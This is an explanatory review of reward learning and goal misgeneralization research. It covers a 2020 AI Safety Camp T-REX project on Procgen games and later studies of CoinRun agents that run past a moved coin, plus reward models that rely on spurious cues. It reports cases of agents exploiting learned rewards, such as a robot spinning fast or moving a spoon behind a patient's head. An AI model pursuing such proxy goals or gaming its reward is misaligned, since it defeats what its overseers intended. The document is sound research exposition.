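# Anton Makiievskyi's 2020 reward-learning project and later research on goal misgeneralization

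## How a reward is learned and how an agent can learn the wrong goal

In 2020, Anton Makiievskyi, Liang Zhou and Max Chiswick set out to test whether a reward function learned from examples of play still works on new levels of a video game. They were a team at the fourth AI Safety Camp, where early-career researchers collaborate on safety projects, and they called their project *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*. A team at the next camp used games from the same collection. Its paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, posted in 2021 and published in 2022), showed that an agent can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward.

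Both teams worked with reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. At each timestep, an agent receives an observation from its environment, in these games a 64-by-64-pixel image, and takes one of 15 possible actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from everything the agent has observed and done so far to a probability distribution over its next action. Here the policy is a neural network.

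A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step, and training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. In CoinRun, a game that both teams used, the only reward is 10 points for touching a coin. With γ at 0.999, the coin adds about 9.5 points to the return if the agent reaches it in 50 steps and about 6.1 if it takes 500, so the agent gets a higher return by reaching the coin sooner.

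The reward function is separate from the agent. During training, an algorithm uses the rewards to change the network's weights so that actions that led to a high return become more likely. After training, the network can play without a reward function. Looking at the reward function therefore can't show whether the finished policy aims at what earned the reward.

### Two places to lose an intention

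Leike and colleagues divide the problem of getting an agent to do what someone wants into learning what to achieve and learning how to achieve it. A failure in either part can lead the agent to do something the person didn't intend.

It is easy to express an intention as a reward function when a game keeps score, but hard in most other settings. Makiievskyi and colleagues give the example of a backflip, taken from earlier work on learning from human preferences. A formula that rewards a good backflip is hard to write, and an agent can exploit a formula that is only nearly right. For example, an agent rewarded for clearing up broken glass may break more glass to clear up. In reward learning, a person instead compares short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict rewards that give the preferred clip the higher total. A ranking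 of whole games can be used instead of clip comparisons. The agent then trains on the reward model's predictions instead of the score.

A learned reward model can also be wrong. As Leike and colleagues point out, machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs similar to their training data, but a reward model has to be accurate in situations the agent has never visited. They reproduce an Atari result in which earlier researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's predicted reward kept rising while its real game score plummeted.

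Even if the reward function is perfect, the policy can still come out wrong. Leike and colleagues call this the "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward model and the reward function that a perfect observer would infer from the agent's behaviour. Most of the causes they list are ways for training to fail, such as rewards that are too sparse or an agent that explores too little. Langosco and colleagues studied goal misgeneralization, in which training succeeds by every ordinary measure but the agent competently pursues a different goal once conditions change.

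Makiievskyi and colleagues studied reward learning in their 2020 project, while Langosco and colleagues studied policy training in their 2022 paper. The 2020 team also trained some new agents on their learned rewards, but they were evaluating the reward model. Langosco and colleagues had no reward model to evaluate, because their agents trained on the correct reward, taken directly from the game.

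In 2018, Leike and colleagues judged unfamiliar conditions a more severe problem for the reward model than for the policy, because further training can sometimes repair a policy as long as the reward model is intact. That is reasonable, but it depends on someone noticing that the policy needs repair.

### Why the teams used generated games

For years, researchers commonly scored game-playing agents on the same levels the agents had trained on. *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, OpenAI's announcement of CoinRun, likened this to "testing on your training set". An Atari game presents the same levels in the same order, so a high score may come from skill or from memory, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

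*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun to separate the two. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, and there are 2³² seeds, so the supply of levels is practically endless. The player starts at the far left and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a coin at the far right. A level ends when the player dies or touches the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

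They trained nine agents, eight on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and one on an unlimited supply, then tested each on levels it had never met. They ran the whole experiment five times, with two kinds of network: a small three-layer one common in Atari research, and a larger one called IMPALA. Some of the results, as percentages of levels solved:

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, new levels |
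|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Cobbe and colleagues found that the small network overfit substantially (it performed well on its training levels but worse on others) when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and still overfit somewhat at 16,000. These results are historical, since they come from two 2019 networks trained with one recipe, and IMPALA had already cut the gap at 4,000 levels from about 12 points to under 2.

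CoinRun then became the first game in Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) released the suite in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* so that conclusions would not depend on a single environment. Across the suite, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test. The researchers also tested the worry about Atari directly by training agents on a fixed sequence of levels. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the sequence, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games' levels in general.

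A small gap does not prove competence either. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that a model that does no better than chance in both training and testing has a gap of zero.

### New levels and changed rules

Kirk and colleagues also sort tests by how the test levels relate to the training levels. The two sets may be identical, as in Atari, or contain different levels from the same distribution, as is normally the case in Procgen. They may also come from different distributions.

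In CoinRun, held-out test levels come from the same generator as the training levels, but with new seeds. The generator varies the number and type of platform sections and the placement of crates and obstacles, but it always puts the coin at the right end of the level. An agent that has learned to run right and stay alive will therefore win every level the generator can produce, so testing on held-out levels can't detect this behaviour, however many levels are used. Such a test is still a good way to detect an agent that has memorised layouts.

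To detect that agent, somebody has to change the level generator so that the coin moves. Langosco and colleagues ran this kind of test, which is a test under distribution shift. They trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it was in a random accessible place.

CoinRun's design was reasonable for its purpose, since its makers wanted to measure memorisation and kept everything else simple. They also built a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, with several coins scattered at random. Running right would not have been enough there, but they used the variant to study overfitting in agents that need memory. CoinRun itself gives experimenters no control over the factor that matters here, the coin's position. Kirk and colleagues criticise benchmarks that rely purely on procedural generation for the same reason, because an experimenter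 who can only pick seeds cannot vary one factor while keeping the rest fixed. They recommend combining generated levels with factors that the experimenter controls.

### Two rewards on two levels

One CoinRun level might have the coin at the right-hand end, and another might have it in the middle. A run through either level can earn 10 points under each of two candidate rewards, "touch the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". The first is the real reward. The second is a proxy, a goal that matches the real one in training but can diverge from it later.

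| Coin | What the agent does | "Touch the coin" | "Reach the right-hand end" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end | Dies on the way | 0 | 0 |
| Right-hand end | Runs to the end | 10 | 10 |
| Middle | Dies before the coin | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | Touches the coin, which ends the level | 10 | 0 |
| Middle | Jumps over the coin and runs to the end | 0 | 10 |

On the level with the coin at the end, the two columns match no matter what the agent does. Each additional level of that kind adds two more matching rows. More of these levels will teach the agent to handle more kinds of chasm, but they give no information about which of the two rewards it is supposed to earn, whereas a single level with the coin in the middle does.

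*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a definition. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy on that level is also optimal for the true goal. It is "possibly" distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount. It is only "possibly" distinguishing because other proxy-seeking policies may still score well on the true goal. For example, an agent could run to the end and then come back for the coin, losing only a little reward to discounting.

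The definition lets them ask what happens when training includes a few distinguishing levels. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops short of the optimum, say within ε of it, so if α is no larger than ε, training can stop at this policy. If the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, for example, ignoring it lowers the average return by at most 0.001. In ordinary CoinRun α is exactly zero, so even perfect optimisation would not favour a policy that pursues the coin.

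*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a more general version of the argument. Suppose two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training environment, but in some other environment every policy that is optimal for the second objective does very poorly on the first. If a training process may return any capable agent that does well in training, it may return one that misgeneralises in that other environment.

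The same table applies to a reward model. If a person ranks only games in which the coin sits at the right-hand end, the rankings fit both columns equally well, so the reward model could learn either. Researchers had long known that more than one reward can explain the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues add that a similar problem arises when a policy is trained on a known, correct reward.

These arguments show only that an agent could learn the wrong goal. When the training data fit more than one goal, which goal the agent learns depends on which is easier for the network and training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the real goal when the proxy uses simpler features or gives more frequent guidance, and "go right" plausibly has both advantages over "find the coin". Nobody has a full theory of this yet. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding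 Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, then put them in mazes with two objects and counted which they reached first. The training rewards had not specified which object to prefer, but the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. A single ranking of objects for each agent, fitted to some of the pairs, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the others. Shape tended to matter more than colour.

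A low score after a distribution shift can have different causes. In the table, the agent that dies before reaching a coin in the middle and the agent that jumps over it both get 0 for "touch the coin". The death may be a capability failure, where the agent does nothing competent under the new conditions. The agent that jumps goes on to run cleanly to the far wall, which is goal misgeneralization. To tell the two apart, someone has to look at what the agent did. Langosco and colleagues ask whether its path through the level is more probable if it is pursuing some reward or if it is following an arbitrary policy with no goal.

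## Tests of learned reward functions: the 2020 project and what followed

Makiievskyi and colleagues built their experiments on T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. The code was public, and the method was meant to learn a reward from as few as 12 recorded games, without anyone giving feedback while the agent trained.

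### How T-REX turns a ranking into a reward

T-REX starts with recorded runs ranked from worst to best. Twelve runs give only 66 pairs, which is very few for training a neural network that has to process images, so Brown and colleagues cut the runs into snippets. They take snippets of equal length from two runs and label the one from the higher-ranked run as better. The label is often wrong, since a good run has dull stretches, but they accept the errors because this method gives them thousands of training pairs.

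The reward model assigns a number to each observation in a snippet, and the sum is the snippet's predicted reward. Call it R̂ᵢ for the snippet from the worse run i and R̂ⱼ for the one from the better run j. The model's probability that j beats i is

P(j beats i) = exp(R̂ⱼ) / (exp(R̂ᵢ) + exp(R̂ⱼ))

Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, which is −log P summed over all pairs. If the model predicts 2 for the better snippet and 1 for the worse, P is about 0.73 and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If it reverses these scores, P is about 0.27 and the pair adds 1.31. A new agent then trains on the finished reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

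In seven of eight Atari games, the resulting agents beat the best demonstration in the ranking. They averaged 221 points in Breakout, where the best demonstration had scored 32, but scored nothing in Hero.

To pair Atari snippets, Brown and colleagues first picked a starting time tᵢ in the worse run, then a starting time tⱼ in the better run that was the same or later. They found that this worked better than fully random pairing, probably in part because it encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses.

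The rule also makes how late a snippet occurs a very good predictor of the label. Suppose a reward model ignored the game and output c × t, which is proportional to elapsed time. For snippets of length L, the two predicted rewards would differ by cL(tⱼ − tᵢ), which is never negative. This model would rank every untied pair correctly, and with a large c its loss on those pairs would be close to zero. In an Atari game, where the level is always the same, this may do little harm because later snippets usually show more progress. The Breakout model gave its lowest reward to a screen with every brick intact, which occurs at the start of the game, when the player has made the least progress.

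Brown and colleagues also squashed the predicted rewards into the range from 0 to 1 before training the agent. Every extra step then adds a positive reward, so the agent gains by staying alive no matter what is on the screen. In Pong, they found that the learned reward favoured longer games without a clear win or loss.

But T-REX can learn more than how late in a run a snippet occurs. Brown and colleagues tested it on simulated robots that had to move forward quickly. They paired snippets at random from runs that all lasted 1,000 steps, so a reward function that tracked only elapsed time would rank the pairs no better than chance. For a robot called HalfCheetah, T-REX was given only the nine worst runs. The best of these covered a distance of 12.5, and the agent T-REX produced covered 46.9.

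### The 2020 experiments

What follows rests on a draft that the team left unfinished in July 2020, not on their finished Medium post.

Makiievskyi and colleagues chose four Procgen games that differ in play and in how they give rewards. They used CoinRun; FruitBot, where the player eats fruit and avoids other food; StarPilot, a shooter; and BigFish, where a small fish grows by eating others. They trained agents with PPO on the true reward and saved copies along the way. For each game, randomly chosen copies played 2,000 different levels, producing one demonstration per level, ranging from clumsy to skilled. The team set aside 500 demonstrations for testing and drew training sets of 9, 12, 15, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 from the other 1,500, with five random seeds for each size. They expected more demonstrations to give better rewards and the smallest sets to lead to overfitting.

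They measured accuracy (how often the reward model picked the snippet from the run with the higher total reward) and the correlation between predicted and true reward. Accuracy was decent, but the correlations were erratic and sometimes strongly negative. In exploratory runs, new agents trained on the learned rewards played very badly. The draft has placeholders where the plots should be, so there are no figures for these results.

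The poor correlations may be partly due to differences in run length. If snippets are of equal length, adding a constant to the predicted reward for every step leaves the loss unchanged, but it changes the totals for whole runs. A constant of −0.1 per step takes 10 points off a run of 100 steps and 50 off a run of 500. If longer runs earn more, the correlation can turn negative while accuracy on snippets stays the same. The team noticed that taking the absolute value of each prediction fixed some of the very negative correlations, which is consistent with this explanation because every extra step then adds to the total. They later dropped this method for lack of a justification. The explanation is only a guess, since it assumes that they correlated totals over whole runs, which they don't specify.

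When the team plotted the predictions over time, they saw a "U" shape. The model gave negative rewards at the start of a run and gradually higher ones later, as if it had learned little except that later states are better. They weren't sure how it could infer the elapsed time on a level it hadn't seen before. They mainly suspected the background, because Procgen uses a fixed number of background images, but they had not yet found a way to remove the backgrounds and check.

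T-REX's pairing rule could have produced the "U" by itself. The team rewrote the core of T-REX for Procgen and don't report whether they kept the rule. If they did, and also used it to pair the test snippets, a model that could infer the time from the screen would have scored well on accuracy without having learned anything about the game. The team came to suspect that T-REX agents learn only to survive longer, even in the original experiments. The Pong results support this suspicion, but the results with simulated robots count against so broad a claim.

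The team then labelled each snippet by the true reward earned within it, instead of by the total for the whole run, which gave the reward model information that T-REX is not supposed to have. Performance improved a lot in several games, which suggests that the noisy labels were a large part of the problem. The noise must have been especially bad in CoinRun, because a run there earns either 10 or 0. A ranking can only sort such runs into wins and losses, and the start of a win may look just like the start of a loss.

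Even with the true snippet rewards, one fault remained in FruitBot, where the player loses points for picking up the wrong items. Predicted reward rose when true reward rose but did not fall when true reward fell. The team hypothesized that trained agents avoid the bad items, so the demonstrations contained few penalties to learn from. They weren't satisfied with this explanation, because they had deliberately included poor runs, many of them with penalties, and adding more did not help in preliminary tests.

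None of this establishes that T-REX fails because the levels are new. To test that, the team needed a version of the experiment that worked on familiar levels. They built fixed sequences of Procgen levels to imitate Atari but had no solid results from them. They had also planned or started, but not finished, a test of their code on Atari itself, and they had not ruled out coding errors. Makiievskyi and colleagues mention a second reward-learning method in their code repository, but they report results only for T-REX in the draft.

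### Comparing two rewards without training an agent

The team had hoped for a better measure than correlation. Adam Gleave, a researcher at Berkeley, sent them a working paper and code for EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). They spent a few days trying to fit EPIC into their experiments, without success, and wondered whether their training objective was not good enough.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) published the method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Rewards that look very different can lead to the same best behaviour. Let Φ be any score for states of the game and γ the discount factor. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ does not change which policies are best, because over a run the additions cancel except at the ends. For example, the change could be a bonus for approaching the coin and a matching penalty for moving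 away. Such a change can lower a plain correlation between two rewards and so be mistaken for an error.

EPIC removes it before comparing. For each reward R, it computes

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where a is the action taken, E is an average, and the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If ρ is the correlation between the two corrected rewards, their distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones. In a simple task on a line, Gleave and colleagues compared two equivalent rewards by correlating the totals for whole runs and got a distance of 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.37. EPIC correctly gave a distance of practically zero. The 2020 team's poor correlations are therefore weak evidence on their own that the rewards were bad. The poor agents are better evidence,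 although an agent can also fail because its own training went wrong.

Gleave and colleagues then learned several rewards in a maze and used them to train agents in a version with the wall moved. A reward learned from preferences had a distance of 0.069 from the true one, and agents trained on it got a return of −5.0 in the new maze, slightly better than the −6.6 from training on the true reward. Two rewards from AIRL, a method that infers a reward from expert demonstrations, had distances of 0.57 and 0.78 and led to returns of −22.7 and −29.0. So a learned reward can still train agents well after the environment changes, at least in a small maze.

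EPIC depends on the data used for the comparison, though. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward that matched the true reward except at a "mirage", a spot that gives more reward than the real goal. On data from random play, which rarely reaches that spot, the distance was only 0.017, but agents trained on the reward performed very badly. Adding expert play to the data raised the distance to 0.397. They also proved an upper limit on how much true return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. The limit is proportional to both the EPIC distance and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The second term is 1,000 when γ is 0.999, so in a long game a small distance may guarantee very little.

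### Accurate rankings, bad agents

The most worrying pattern in the 2020 draft was a reward model that ranked runs fairly well but produced useless agents. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) reproduced this in a much better controlled experiment in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used simulated robot tasks in which the robot had to reach for a target, feed a patient or scratch an itch. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons, which a program labelled using the true reward. They trained agents on either the learned or the true reward and counted successes.

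| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The agents did optimise the learned rewards. In the reaching task, the agent trained on the learned reward averaged 45.0 on it, while the agent that actually reached the target averaged 3.4. The first agent folded its arm and spun very fast, because speed correlated slightly with reward in the training data. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In most training runs the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to assign higher rewards to lower signed distances, and the signed distance keeps falling as the spoon moves behind the head.

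Tien and colleagues found that training an agent on a learned reward itself creates a distribution shift. The agent looks for whatever the reward model scores highly, which takes it into situations the comparisons never covered. Their robots failed even though the task had not changed, so the 2020 team's agents could have failed the same way even on familiar levels.

They also tested noise in the preferences. Policy performance fell sharply while accuracy stayed high, and one set of models with 99.5 percent validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models that were trained on less data and reached 98.5 percent. Their noise simulated imperfect human judges, whereas T-REX's noise comes from labelling a snippet according to the whole run it was taken from. Still, the result fits the improvement that the 2020 team saw with true snippet rewards, and it is a reason not to be too reassured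 by that team's decent accuracy.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied a related failure in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. In many preference-learning systems, an agent and a reward model train together, and researchers judge the reward model by how well that agent does. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the reward model and trained a new agent from scratch. In HalfCheetah, they ran reward learning ten times for each setting and trained five new agents on each learned reward. As the original agent's training increased from 1 million to 8 million steps, it did better, but the new agents did worse.

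Their explanation is that a well-trained agent produces mostly good runs, so the reward model is trained on few comparisons that would help an agent just starting to learn. They did not find a significant effect of this kind in small gridworlds. The failures there came from spuriously high reward predictions in places the data did not cover, and averaging five reward models eliminated the failures.

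This supports the 2020 team's decision to train new agents on the finished reward, which can expose faults that don't show in the original agent's score. It explains the team's failures less well, because their demonstrations came from every stage of training.

### Clues on the screen

The background problem the team suspected is one example of a reward model relying on something visible that merely accompanies reward. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, released that December, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) looked for this kind of reliance. They trained each reward model directly on the true rewards from expert play, which is an easier learning problem than the one T-REX solves. They then mapped which pixels affected the model's output and tested their guesses by feeding it altered screens.

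In one gridworld, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block, which it then covered. The reward model had learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible. When Michaud and colleagues deleted the block from the image, the model predicted a reward of about 1, although the agent had not reached the goal. In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward model relied mostly on the score display, where pixels change only when the player scores. Brown and colleagues had masked the scores in their Atari experiments to prevent this.

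These results make the background hypothesis plausible, but Michaud and colleagues did not test Procgen or the idea that a model can infer the time from a background. They also found that a wrong rule may do little harm to an agent's performance. When they added a second goal to the gridworld, the model's outputs changed completely, yet agents trained on those outputs did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. In Seaquest without a score display, the model's predictions became much noisier, but an agent trained on them still got a return of 540, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward. With the display, the returns were 712 and 1,746.

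### Penalties missing from the data

In FruitBot, the team suspected that the reward model had seen too few penalties. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) set up a clear example of this problem in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*. A simulated robot waters plants in a 10-by-10 room. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one, but it can observe these rewards only in the left half of the room. A reward model learns from the left half and predicts the rewards in the right half.

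With the same plants on both sides, the model was almost perfectly accurate, and its average squared error in the unobserved half was 1.004 times its error in the observed half. They then added cacti to the unobserved half only. Watering a cactus lost the robot a point, but the robot watered cacti about as often as plants, though they looked different, and the error ratio rose above 2 billion. The ratio was so large because the error in the observed half was almost zero. Mistaking a cactus for a dry plant gives a squared error of only 4.

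As a remedy, they trained 500 reward models and had the robot plan for the more pessimistic ones. In a test with unfamiliar plants, the ordinary reward model led the robot to water one kind about four times per episode, though this varied widely between runs. The cautious versions watered that kind about a fifth as often and the familiar plants somewhat more.

The experiment shows that the 2020 team's mechanism can occur, in that a reward model trained without examples of a penalty may predict something quite different where the penalty applies. It doesn't establish what went wrong in FruitBot, where the training data did include penalties. Another difference is that Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained on observed rewards rather than rankings.

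### Do learned rewards carry over?

Results since 2020 depend heavily on the learning method. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested rewards inferred from expert demonstrations. They gave their method, also called BC-IRL, 100 demonstrations of a robot arm reaching for points in a small region, then used the learned reward to train new agents on a larger region. In the easiest version of the test, agents trained on BC-IRL's reward succeeded every time, and agents trained on AIRL's reward succeeded 96 percent of the time. In the hardest version, the rates were 76 and 34 percent.

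They attributed the difference to the objective each method uses to learn a reward. AIRL's reward was high near the demonstrated paths and uniformly low elsewhere, so it gave no guidance to an agent starting somewhere new. BC-IRL adjusts the reward until an agent training on it acts like the expert, and in a simple navigation task this produced a reward that rose towards the goal from every direction. AIRL's agents also found the goal in that task when given three times as much training. A new agent can therefore perform poorly because a reward is hard to learn from, even if the reward is highest in the right place.

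Later research supports the 2020 team's basic worry for rewards learned from preferences, the kind closest to T-REX. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) report that strong models trained on preference labels from weaker ones can look successful on data like their training data and still fail to transfer to other preference datasets. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on both preferences and the stated reasons for them, which a bare ranking lacks. Compared with other methods, this improved reward accuracy under distribution shift by up to 1.5 times and agents' performance in new tasks by up to 2 times.

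## Tests of trained agents: goal misgeneralization in CoinRun and mazes

An agent trained on a learned reward may behave badly because the reward is wrong. Langosco and colleagues ruled out this cause by training agents on the game's own, correct reward.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

Call the training reward R, the intended objective. An agent's goal misgeneralises if, after a distribution shift, the agent earns little of R but still acts capably, as if it were pursuing some other reward R′. The trouble is that someone can invent a reward to fit almost any behaviour after the fact. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of the agent's trajectory τ, its path through the level. Either the agent is pursuing some reward, or it is a "device", a policy that follows a fixed rule without any goal. The probability of the trajectory under each explanation is a weighted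 average over all the candidates:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The weights η give the prior plausibility of each reward R or device d. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories. The same quantities also help infer the agent's goal, since the probability of a reward R after observing τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R).

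They checked this definition on a 20-by-20 grid, where any accessible square could be the goal and a device could see only what kind of square it was facing. They scripted the runs instead of training agents. In the table, a lower −log p means the explanation makes the run more probable.

| Scripted run | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that the run has a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
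| Goes to the usual place although the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula correctly classifies random wandering as a capability failure. It classifies running to the goal's old location as goal-directed behavior, which counts as goal misgeneralization because the reward is low.

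These answers depend on which devices are allowed. A trained network is a rule that turns screens into actions, so a rich enough set of devices would include it, and the comparison would then depend mostly on the prior weights. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful weights are hard to choose and that the sums quickly become intractable in large environments. They did not compute the sums for the video games and instead judged the agents by their behavior.

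In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues proposed a broader definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. They added the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting, meaning that a little extra training would get it to do so. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, an agent that runs past a coin on a ledge it has never learned to reach could count as having a wrong goal, but Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure.

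Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, because otherwise it tends to memorise action sequences that fail when the environment changes. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but diverges from it at test. Most real tasks meet both conditions, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the proxy.

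### CoinRun with the coin moved

They trained their CoinRun agents with PPO for 200 million timesteps on 100,000 generated levels. When they moved the coin at test time, the agents still dodged obstacles and reached the end of the level but generally ran past the coin.

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Random placement in 2 percent of levels greatly reduced how often the agents missed the coin and went on to the end, and larger shares helped more. At 2 percent, ignoring the coin would lower an agent's average return by at most 2 percent of the maximum, so a fairly weak training signal was enough to correct the goal here.

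An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers worked out how often a policy would pass through an invisible coin. Even the agents that had never seen a moved coin in training missed the visible coin somewhat less often than such a policy would. The coin may therefore have attracted them slightly. The usual summary, that the agent ignores the coin, omits this possibility.

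Shah and colleagues, at DeepMind, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They averaged the results over ten training seeds and ran 1,000 test episodes. Their agents also ran to the end and typically ignored the coin, even though the training set had almost 100 million levels, a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues used. The agents earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible. This is the cleaner comparison, because it tests the same agent and changes only whether it can see the coin.

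When Shah and colleagues spread the coin evenly over the last 20 percent of the level in training, their agents learned to collect it anywhere. They describe this as mild diversity, and the coin did move only short distances. But they placed it in steps of 10 percent of the level's length, so it would have been short of the end in about two-thirds of training levels, much more than 2 percent. Neither experiment shows how far or how often the coin has to move in general for agents to learn to collect it.

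### What the critic predicts

PPO trains two networks that share most of their layers. The actor is the policy. The critic predicts the discounted future reward, and PPO uses its predictions to estimate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's prediction was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. On ordinary levels, an accurate critic's predictions should rise too, because discounting makes a nearby coin worth more than a distant one and an agent near the end has fewer chances left to die. The rise alone therefore doesn't show a fault in the critic, or in any other reward predictor whose output rises during a run, including the 2020 team's reward models.

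Removing the coin distinguishes between the two possibilities. The coin is the only source of reward, so without it an accurate critic should predict no reward, even at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no significant difference at any stage, and the predictions were high at the end with or without it. The critic had learned to predict reward from the agent's position in the level, or from something correlated with that position.

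The critic may have learned to value the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers mapped which pixels most affected the critic's output, the wall mattered at least as much as the coin. Going right and going to the wall look the same when the wall is solid, so they made it permeable to test which the actor had learned. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. In the typical episode they plot, the critic's prediction peaked just before the agent reached the wall.

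So the actor and the critic had learned different proxies, although they had trained together on the same correct reward. Langosco and colleagues conclude that an actor could learn the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one. This mismatch also means researchers can't safely infer an agent's goal from its critic.

### Mazes, keys and chests

In Langosco and colleagues' first maze experiment, the agent was a mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large, even when the corner no longer reliably indicated where the cheese was.

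Their keys-and-chests game shows that an agent can learn a proxy that matches the reward only imperfectly in training. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In testing, with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

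In another maze, the goal was a yellow line in a random place, so no location could serve as a proxy. In testing, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agent generalised by colour rather than shape.

Later work complicates that conclusion. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that shrinking the image to the agent's 64-by-64-pixel view made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent may sometimes have chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects to remove this difference, shrank the maze to 5 by 5 squares and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed.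 Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to how a screen encodes colour. Yellow uses both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line, but it can see a yellow gem. An apparent preference for yellow may therefore just reflect which channel the agent learned to use. In their tests on black backgrounds, an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line.

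They also trained 512 agents to find a white line, again changing only the seed. Exactly one of these became a capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A test of a few agents would probably have missed it.

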